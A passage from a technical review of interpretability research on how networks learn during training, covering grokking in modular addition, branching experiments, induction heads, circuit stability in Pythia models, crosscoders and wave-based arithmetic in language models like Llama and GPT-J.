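Nanda and colleagues had triggered similar spikes in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of its loss. When Barron and colleagues corrected the loss, the spikes disappeared. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, all five seeds grokked sooner, and average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, it rose to 85%.

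The correction computes the loss as ln(1 + e^(−m)), using a standard function that stays accurate when e^(−m) is tiny. For checkpoints from a finished run, a researcher can count how many training sums have a loss of exactly zero in the number format used for training. If most do at some checkpoint, a flat stretch after it is weak evidence of how the network would otherwise have developed.

### Testing causes by branching a run

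A measure that changes smoothly before test accuracy jumps may still have nothing to do with the jump. One way to test for a cause is branching, which means restarting training from a saved checkpoint with a single change and comparing the result with an unchanged control branch. Comparing whole runs is less informative. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned addition and multiplication together took about 13,300 steps to generalise on addition with a weight decay of 1 and about 98,000 with 0.1, and they never generalised without weight decay. This comparison shows that weight decay matters at some point in training, but it doesn't show when.

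Switching off weight decay at epoch 5,000 would test whether weight decay drives circuit formation. The table lists branches that would test three other claims about the standard run.

| Claim | Change | Comparison | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay drives cleanup | switch it off at epoch 9,400 | leave it on | test accuracy stays low although restricted loss is low |
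| The network needs frequency 14 to generalise on time | remove it from the weights at epoch 5,000 and keep it out | remove as much weight from other frequencies | only the first branch generalises late or never |
| The checkpoint already contains a general method | replace the training sums with new ones | give the new sums to a network that had memorised random answers | the first branch learns the new sums much faster |

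The researcher also has to remove frequency 14 from the optimiser's running averages, which would otherwise push it back into the weights. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from a saved network's output without training it further, so their ablations don't answer this question. Varma and colleagues did change the data partway through training in their ungrokking experiments, but they started from networks that had already generalised.

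Two training runs can have the same accuracy even after they have diverged, so matching accuracy doesn't show that a run was reproduced exactly. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) ran pairs of branches from each of 114 checkpoints of one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97. Both branches in a pair started with the same weights and optimiser state and used the same batches, but one had three times the weight decay for 200 steps. Before measuring anything, Truong ran control branches twice and required the weights, optimiser state and scores to match to the last bit.

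Truong compared the logarithm of the test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint. Accuracy would have been nearly useless, because it was below 1% for 61% of the checkpoints and above 99% for another 14%. Three repeats with different batches gave similar responses, with a reliability of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Truong also tested whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint could identify checkpoints from other runs that would respond the same way. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1% over using only loss and weight size. Truong then made placebo versions, which kept the part of each measurement that loss and weight size predict and shuffled the rest between runs. The placebo did at least as well as the real measurements in 30% of the trials, so the apparent improvement may have come from loss and weight size.

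*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports the largest branching experiment covered here, with 239,260 branches from 70 training runs on three tasks, including 16 runs on modular addition. Each branch trained with slightly stronger or weaker weight decay for a short period, then returned to the normal setting. Changes made early in the flat stretch affected the time to generalise, but the effect had no stable relation to the direction or strength of the change. When the change came later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects.

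This is good evidence that weight decay controls how quickly the network moves through the later part of the flat stretch, at least in runs like these, which were selected for having a clear flat stretch. It also shows that a single branch isn't enough, because someone who ran only one from an early checkpoint could have concluded either that weight decay speeds up grokking or that it slows it down.

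In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), researchers trained three transformers on addition modulo 53, copied them at epoch 900, just after they had generalised, and switched off weight decay in one set of copies. With further training, the part of the network's activity that carries the computation spread out only in the copies that kept weight decay. This suggests that weight decay, and not just further training, drives this late change.

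In the other experiment, *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1 at epoch 3,049, when a proposed warning signal peaked. The network generalised 284 epochs later, while a network kept at 0.1 was still at chance after 4,000 epochs. This shows that stronger decay helped, but not that the signal's peak was the right time to apply it, because the experiment had no branch with the same increase at another time. Xu's experiments with restricted gradients had a similar weakness in their controls.

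### A checklist

- Compute excluded loss for all 56 frequencies, and keep the separate curves as well as the maximum.
- Plot the size of the weights next to every new score, and check whether the score changes when all the weights double.
- Test the code on weights with known frequencies and phases.
- Plot both loss and accuracy, and use an ordinary time axis at least once.
- Train at least ten seeds, report the failures, and compare conditions on the same seeds.
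- Record the number format, processor and thread count, and count the training sums whose loss is exactly zero.
- Log the loss at every epoch, so that short events between checkpoints leave a trace.
- Before claiming a cause, run several branches from several checkpoints, each with a control.

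## Does the method work on the checkpoints of language models?

Researchers can repeat the same analysis across a language model's checkpoints and use interventions to test what causes a change. So far they have done this for narrow tasks, such as completing a repeated phrase or choosing between two names. The most detailed accounts cover models with up to about a billion weights, and they are much less complete than the one for modular addition because nobody knows most of what a finished language model computes.

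### Induction heads

An early and influential case came from the AI company Anthropic, where Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed checkpoints from 34 language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the head raises the score of "Dursley". This takes two heads in different layers:

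1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. The induction head compares the current token with these records, finds the match at "Dursley", and raises that token's score.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running the models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

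They also measured in-context learning, which here means how much better a model predicts when it has more preceding text:

in-context learning = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

This difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, so a model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token. The difference then stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads also formed and the loss curve had a small bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which can't combine heads from two layers.

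The models never saw the same text twice, so they had no memorised training set for a general method to replace. The change resembles grokking less than it resembles the sudden drops that Nanda and colleagues saw when their addition networks had unlimited data.

Olsson and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning in two ways. First, they changed the design so that a single layer could do the whole job. An attention head decides where to take information from by comparing the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. In the altered models, each key also contained part of the previous one:

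new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is learned during training. One-layer models of this kind developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual. In a second experiment, removing induction heads from small trained models eliminated almost all in-context learning in those without MLP layers.

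The evidence gets weaker as the models get larger. The table gives the researchers' own ratings.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Large, up to 13 billion weights | medium, from correlations and known mechanisms | medium, from correlations |

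Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run for the large models, and no ablations. With so few checkpoints, changes that happen at different times can easily seem simultaneous. The researchers also point out that models may learn a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this stage. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that appear together, and the others might produce much of the in-context learning in a large model.

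Later studies have strengthened parts of this account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer on an artificial task and saw accuracy stay near 50% before jumping to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first-layer heads weren't solving the task alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of them account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

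For larger models, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads was causally necessary in every model tested. It also tracks a spectral signal for each head, and this signal rises when the circuit forms or earlier. But in models with about a billion weights, the strongest signals came from general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so finding the heads that matter for a task also requires a separate test.

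### Why Pythia models temporarily favour the wrong name

Like Pythia-160M, larger Pythia models drop below chance early in training on the naming task (completing "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a basket to" with "Anna"). Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, attribute the dip to attention heads that copy the repeated name to the output before another head starts to lower that name's score.

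The main measure is the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated name. For Pythia-160M, the average difference was lowest at step 2,000, when it was −0.753 and the right name scored higher in only 31.7% of prompts. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve. It would also have been hard to see in the text the model produced, because the repeated name had a probability of about 2.4% and the right one about 1.2%, and in nearly 99% of prompts the most probable next token was neither name.

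The size of the dip depends on the wording. Accuracy was 34% with new names and sentence patterns, but only 3% on 34 varied sentences written by hand. This may be why *Detection Without Suppression* reported 41% for the same model.

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for the part of the prompt that mattered by replacing the model's internal activity at the second "Tom" with activity from a similar prompt that had a different name there. At step 2,000, this raised the score difference from −0.753 to +0.200. In the final model, it lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same size had almost the same effects, so the effects came from disrupting the activity rather than from substituting another name. The activity went from harmful to useful during training, but this test can't show which feature of it was responsible.

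They then tested the copying heads. They used one set of prompts to select heads whose removal helped the early model, and kept that selection fixed for all later tests. On new prompts, they replaced each selected head's output with its average output on sentences with no repeated name. The score difference improved by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the model with 410 million weights and 0.38 in the model with a billion. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name's score to rise relative to that of a third name not in the prompt, the improvement was clear only in the two smaller models.

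A harmful head could raise the repeated name's score without copying it, so another experiment replaced what the heads read at the first "Tom" with "Anna". The heads' contribution shifted towards "Anna" in all three models, which is good evidence that they copy whichever name is there.

To find the suppressing head in Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the final model with an average. They chose the head whose replacement did the most damage and followed it back through the checkpoints.

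| Step | Attention from the end of the prompt to the second "Tom" | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Finally, they copied the final weights of this one head into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Step with lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step | Accuracy with the final head | Share of the later improvement in score difference |
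|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | 81.0% | 41% |

What this head learns later is therefore enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts. Other components must also help the model recover, because accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99% respectively when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output in the final models. Resuming training from step 2,000 with this head's weights frozen would test the head's role more directly.

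The study also avoids part of the hindsight problem that affects restricted loss, because it selects the copying heads for their effect on the early model. Tracing only the final circuit's components back through training could have shown that suppression was weak at step 2,000, but might have missed what was pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Dahiya and Blondin limit their detailed account to three sizes of Pythia. They saw similar reversals in other Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, two GPT-2 models and one OLMo model, but did not establish that copying and suppressing heads caused them. The released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they could date the changes more precisely only in the dense rerun. They also can't say why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once the copying heads have raised a name's score, or the order may come from the training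 text.

### Do circuits stay the same as training continues?

If training kept replacing a model's circuits, a circuit found in the finished model would be a poor guide to earlier checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by searching for circuits at every released checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used the naming task and three others: choosing the right pronoun, choosing the right verb form, and completing a range of years with a later year.

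They defined a circuit as a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. To find a circuit, they estimated how much each connection matters and kept the most important ones. They then checked the circuit by running the model on a normal prompt while giving every connection outside the circuit the values it would have on a misleading prompt.

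Models of different sizes learned these tasks after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy the right name in the naming task and heads that suppress repeated names appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This fits Dahiya and Blondin's timing, since step 3,000 is about 6 billion tokens.

However, individual heads did not keep their roles. One head in Pythia-160M started moving names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another specialised in predicting the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11, but lost this role late in training while a head in a different layer took it up. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

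The overall method for the naming task was more stable. Tigges and colleagues divided it into steps, such as detecting the repeated name and using this to copy the other name, and measured how much the model depended on each. Most steps accounted for more than 50% of the relevant effect, and the last one for more than 70%, with no dramatic change after the circuit had formed. A checkpoint study that follows one named head can therefore suggest that the model has lost a function when other heads have taken it over. Searching for every head with that function at each checkpoint is safer.

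These results are compatible with the reversal that Dahiya and Blondin found, because Tigges and colleagues measured stability only after all parts of the circuit were present. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. They also studied only simple tasks that small models can learn, and a harder task may allow more than one method.

### Do different seeds give the same result?

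Most language model studies use only one training run per model size. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes in the PolyPythias. The runs developed in broadly similar ways. Accuracy on several standard tests began to improve around step 1,000, and simple classifiers could read more grammatical information from the models' internal activity between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

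The models still gave different answers to many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 63% of all the questions.

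Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, had unusual final accuracy on the standard tests and were the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Someone studying only one of these two could have mistaken an instability for a normal stage of learning. The final checkpoint can also be misleading, because accuracy in the four smaller sizes fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

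This work compares behaviour and the information inside the models, but not their circuits. Dahiya and Blondin come closer to a causal comparison. The dip occurred in all nine PolyPythias runs they examined, with accuracy falling to between 15% and 36%. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a third name improved the score difference every time. They did not repeat their tests of copying heads on these runs. In both GPT-2 runs, the damage from repetition came before the suppressing head mattered. However, the suppressing head differed between the runs, much as key frequencies differ between seeds of the addition network.

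### Finding features when nobody knows the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for at each checkpoint, but researchers don't know what to look for in the case of most language model abilities. They can still track general properties of the weights, as *Basic facts about language models during training* does for Pythia. In every model size examined, the distribution of certain attention weights changed shape fairly suddenly at about step 20,000. A measurement like this doesn't show whether any ability depends on the change.

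Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to find the parts worth tracking. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. One feature might be active on plural nouns. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in the next, so they have to match the features afterwards. *sparse features through time* reports that this worked for checkpoints of Pythia-70M. But He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, consider matching error-prone, because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

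A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran the same text through three checkpoints and trained a crosscoder on the activity in a middle layer. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the checkpoints' activities on one token, the crosscoder computes

feature strengths: f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

reconstruction for checkpoint c: D_c f + d_c

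The strengths f are the same for all three checkpoints, but each has its own tables E_c and D_c and its own constant d_c. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the use of many features. If a feature's vector in D_c has almost no length at the first checkpoint but is long at the third, the feature appeared in between.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to models with about a billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM series. To see which features mattered for choosing the right verb form, they estimated how much removing each one would reduce the model's preference for the right verb, then calculated how the effect was divided among the checkpoints:

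share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

For Pythia, one crosscoder covered checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at these checkpoints, so it became important after the first one. A feature for word endings such as the "-ans" in "vans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models first learn features tied to particular tokens and later learn more general ones.

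The formula doesn't distinguish effects that help the right answer from effects that harm it. A feature that harms the right answer at an early checkpoint and helps it equally at a later one gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. The formula therefore wouldn't show a reversal like the one at the second name in Dahiya and Blondin's prompts, so anyone using it should also plot the signed effects.

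Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features start to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones form later. They relate this to two phases of training, in which the model first learns the statistics of its text and then learns features.

The choice of checkpoints can change such results. He, Shen and colleagues fitted a shared dictionary to the unembedding weights of models at 32 checkpoints each. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded, but that share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Dictionaries also leave out some of the model, and theirs explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the weights they covered.

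### When the output lags behind what the model has learned

The unembedding, which turns a model's internal activity into output scores, also changes during training, so an early checkpoint may contain information that its unembedding can't yet use. He, Shen and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512 the classifier made almost no errors, but the model itself still chose between "is" and "are" at chance.

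To test whether the unembedding was the cause, they combined the internal activity of one checkpoint with the unembedding of another. This helped a great deal with predicting ordinary text, where the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss on activity from step 256 by 1.50. But no unembedding from an intermediate checkpoint raised Pythia-6.9B above chance at step 512 on the choice between verb forms. The internal activity contained the information, but evidently not yet in a form that any of these unembeddings could use.

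One experiment with small models varied only the unembedding's learning rate. When the unembedding learned faster, its features peaked earlier and the outputs caught up sooner with the information inside the model. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06. Each model had 31 million weights and only one training run. The effect could be smaller in larger models, where the unembedding holds a smaller share of the weights.

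This is a reason to be careful with dates based on outputs, especially in about the first 1% of training, when Pythia's unembedding changes most. It probably doesn't explain most of the dip in the naming task. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head, they kept the early model's unembedding, and the model still scored the right name higher in most prompts.

### What researchers lose when they leave modular addition

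Researchers can test the addition network on every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible inputs of just two tokens, so researchers have to test it on a sample. Tigges and colleagues, for example, used 70 prompts for the naming task. Dahiya and Blondin's figures of 34% and 3% for the same checkpoint show how much the choice of sample can affect the result.

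Researchers also have no formula, like the sum of five waves, to check a language model's circuit against. A circuit that reproduces 80% of the model's performance may still leave out something important, and Tigges and colleagues note that no definitive test of completeness exists.

Repeating a run also takes far more computing. The standard addition network trains in minutes, while Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest models out of their circuit search because they needed too much computing, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights for the same reason. Most studies therefore rely on checkpoints that somebody else chose to save. The table lists the main public ones that researchers used in 2025 and 2026.

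| Models | Number of weights | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 for each size |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | 154 for each of nine extra runs per size |
| GPT-2 models from Stanford's Mistral project | 124 million and 355 million | 600 for each of ten runs |
| OLMo | 1 billion | studies have used copies from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens |
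| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | at least 32 |
| OLMoE, in which only part of the model is active on each token | 7 billion, of which about 1 billion are active | copies from several points in training |
| BLOOM, trained on many languages | 1 billion | studies have used copies from 550 million to 341 billion tokens |

In 2024, a team led by Madaan trained ten models from different seeds, each with 7 billion weights. The checkpoints would have been valuable for comparing circuits, but the team had not released them as of early 2025.

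## Which findings from modular addition hold in larger models?

Nanda and colleagues reported that a network trained on modular addition adds by combining waves, that it can generalise long after fitting its training data, and that a sudden improvement can result from gradual internal growth. The claim about waves has held up best in larger models. Language models also add with waves, but they use different waves and mostly do so for ordinary addition. There is much less evidence of delayed generalisation. Gradual growth seems to explain some abilities, but few researchers have tested this.

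### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" This looks like addition modulo 12, but Llama works out 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but Llama does not get the answer by moving six steps around it, which would resemble how the one-layer transformer adds angles.

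To show this, Feucht and colleagues located the part of the model's internal activity that carries the answer and copied it from one prompt into another. The two inputs combine in the MLP of layer 18. When activity from "6 + 8 =" was copied into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying activity from the August question into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. This worked for over 60% of the months questions, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and the model never answered the addition prompt with a month.

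The model does represent the months as a circle, but at the position where it computes its answer, the circle became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum was already there. Many of the model's mistakes also came after the addition. When it wrongly answered questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", copying its activity into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

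The addition itself uses waves, each of which repeats after a distance called its period. In the one-layer transformer, frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.1. Llama's waves have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. If the answer is 22, the wave with period 20 also matches 2, 42, 62 and 82, and the wave with period 50 also matches 72, so 22 is the only number below 100 that matches both.

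Short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. At period 100, the cosine that is 1 for the right answer is still 0.998 for the number next to it, but at period 2 it is −1. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Some answers were 100 too high because all six periods divide 100, so these waves have the same values at 14 and 114.

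Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 read a different number with each sum, which is a direct way to make the products of waves that addition needs. On plain addition prompts, both sums respond to both numbers.

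Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model. They could change its answers by altering the waves, but only by making the waves ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that later layers use other information too. Llama could not reliably do explicit modular arithmetic with moduli 7, 12 and 24. It has learned a general way to add, which it also uses for calendar questions, rather than the small network's modular algorithm.

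### How much of the clock algorithm carries over?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had already made the stronger claim that language models use the clock algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes each number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line represents the size of the number, which modular addition doesn't need. The paper tests this description by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the activity at that number with a reconstruction of the activity for the right one. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's score at any layer.

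| Replacement activity | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activity for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activity varies most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix, which also uses only nine terms, does almost as well as the real activity. But it does worse than the nine directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the model's representation of numbers must have further structure that matters for those tasks.

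In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two helices using the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this step. The clock and pizza algorithms differ at this step, so the results are good evidence that the model adds with waves but weak evidence that it uses the clock algorithm. In Llama, the helix for a + b had a smaller effect on the answer than in the other two models.

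Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic and rely on many heuristics, with particular neurons carrying out each one. This conflicts less with the clock account than it seems to, because a neuron that responds whenever the sum is a multiple of five looks like a heuristic on its own but can form a wave together with others of the same period. Feucht and colleagues found such groups in Llama. Researchers still disagree about whether these groups explain nearly all of a model's addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

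Other research supports the idea that models compute an answer's rough size and its exact digits separately. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that MLPs estimate the size of the answer with long-period waves, while attention layers use short-period waves for modular arithmetic. Zhou's team worked mainly with a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on addition. *Close enough?* also describes a different account from Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in a model that processes a three-digit number as one token. A wave with a period of 10 isolates the units digit, so waves and digit circuits can coexist, but waves alone don't explain how a model carries from one digit to the next.

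### A wave can be present without being useful

Finding waves in a model's embedding is not enough to show that the model computes with them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They also found these spikes without using a model, in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text.

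They proved that a large spike can exist even when the last digit is almost impossible to read from the embedding. In a simplified version of their example, each number has a single value:

value = last digit + B × (the number without its last digit)

If B is 0.01, numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 3 have values from 3 to 3.99, and those that end in 4 have values from 4 to 4.99, so the last digit is easy to recover. If B is 1, both 4 and 13 have the value 4. The average values for the ten last digits are equally far apart in both cases, so the spike is the same size.

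Fu and colleagues trained four language models, each with 300 million weights, on altered versions of the same text to see where usable structure comes from. They tested whether a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from the number's embedding, scoring it with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four models had nearly the same spikes.

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
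|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.85 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 0.45 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 0.29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The usable structure therefore comes from the words and other numbers around each number. This structure also helps with arithmetic, since the model trained on unaltered text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the model trained on text with redrawn numbers.

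Fu and colleagues name Nanda's study among those that inferred too much from Fourier spectra. The criticism is fair for the evidence from the embedding alone, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the key frequencies from the network's output, and its loss rose. The experiments on Llama and GPT-J likewise changed the waves and measured the effect on the answers.

The same study shows when modular addition really does occur inside a language model's arithmetic. The models in its experiments store long numbers as tokens of up to three digits, so each token of a long sum satisfies

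answer token = (first token + second token + carry) modulo 1,000

Models trained only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits all learned clear representations of the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the sums were small enough to fit in one token, nothing wrapped around, and the representations differed between optimisers and seeds. Models trained on base-15 numbers instead learned representations of the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The frequencies a model learns therefore depend on how the task divides up the numbers, so researchers can't expect to find the small network's frequencies in a language model.

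### Between the toy network and a language model

Some experiments make the model or the problem more realistic but keep a task with a known answer. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) presents modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. For each language and task, the researchers kept only the MLP's average activity and five wave components. This preserved the solution, and the models also needed these components. The algorithm can therefore persist when the same problem appears in several notations.

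In *Assign and Add*, the transformer uses one addition circuit both for plain numbers and for variables that stand for numbers. Prompts that added the same two numbers produced similar activity just before the last MLP, however they presented those numbers. Llama similarly uses one adder for months, hours and plain numbers.

*Grokking of Diffusion Models* covers models that generate pictures by gradually removing noise. These models grokked modular addition. When each number always had the same picture, they combined periodic representations of the two inputs. With varied pictures, the model did the arithmetic in the early steps of generation and then refined the image. This is good evidence that grokking and the wave solution are not specific to transformers that output one symbol, but the task still has a modulus, which favours waves.

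*A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* uses sparse modular addition, in which only some of the numbers in the input count towards the sum. The researchers found attention circuits they call clustering heads. Learning had two stages, with loss spikes they attribute to the normalisation layers. The standard network omits these layers, which makes it easier to analyse but also removes a source of instability that researchers may meet in larger models.

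### Delayed generalisation when the data hardly repeat

Unlike the addition network, a language model usually makes only about one pass through its training data, so it has little chance to memorise a fixed set of examples first and generalise later.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test questions for each of mathematics, code, common sense and science. They briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it.

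Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed near its final value. Different texts reached this point at different times. Accuracy on the test questions began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and mathematics and code required more memorised text than the other subjects. When they matched groups of texts with similar test questions, they found that accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups.

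This effect differs from the one in modular addition. When a model makes nearly one pass through the data, its loss on a text can level off before it has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might call this generalisation. The texts and the questions also measure different abilities, whereas the training and test sets in modular addition contain the same kind of sum.

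The jumps also depend partly on how the researchers grouped the questions. They sorted them by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. The model must have got each question in a group wrong at the previous checkpoint, or the correct streak would have started earlier, so this sorting guarantees a jump in the group's accuracy. The delay could simply mean that answering the questions is harder than predicting the matched text.

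Their more useful result concerns what changes inside the model after the loss levels off. In each layer, OLMoE sends each token to a few of many small networks called "experts". Li and colleagues recorded each text's pathway through the experts, then measured how much the pathways differed between texts and how smoothly each one ran from layer to layer. The table gives the correlation of each measure with test accuracy.

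| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between pathways | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Smoothness of a pathway | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Loss on separate text | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The model evidently keeps reorganising after its loss on these texts has settled. But the correlations appear to come from only four to six checkpoints, because Li and colleagues left out those before accuracy began its steady rise. The rank correlation they report for mathematics, 0.9487, is exactly the value for four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tie. Any two quantities that rise steadily over so few checkpoints will be strongly correlated. The printed formula for smoothness also gives higher values to less smooth pathways, whereas Li and colleagues interpret higher values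 as smoother, so anyone reusing the measure should check its sign.

Repeating the training data seems to matter more for grokking than network size. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million weights on about 500,000 sums that each fit in one token, going through the data roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW, one seed grokked and the other never generalised. So a network over 1,000 times as large as the standard one can still grok, but two runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

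### Grokking and reasoning in two steps

Grokking also occurs when a transformer has to combine facts. For example, if Anna's mother is Beth and Beth was born in Rome, then Anna's mother was born in Rome. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on artificial facts learned this kind of reasoning only long after they had fitted their training data.

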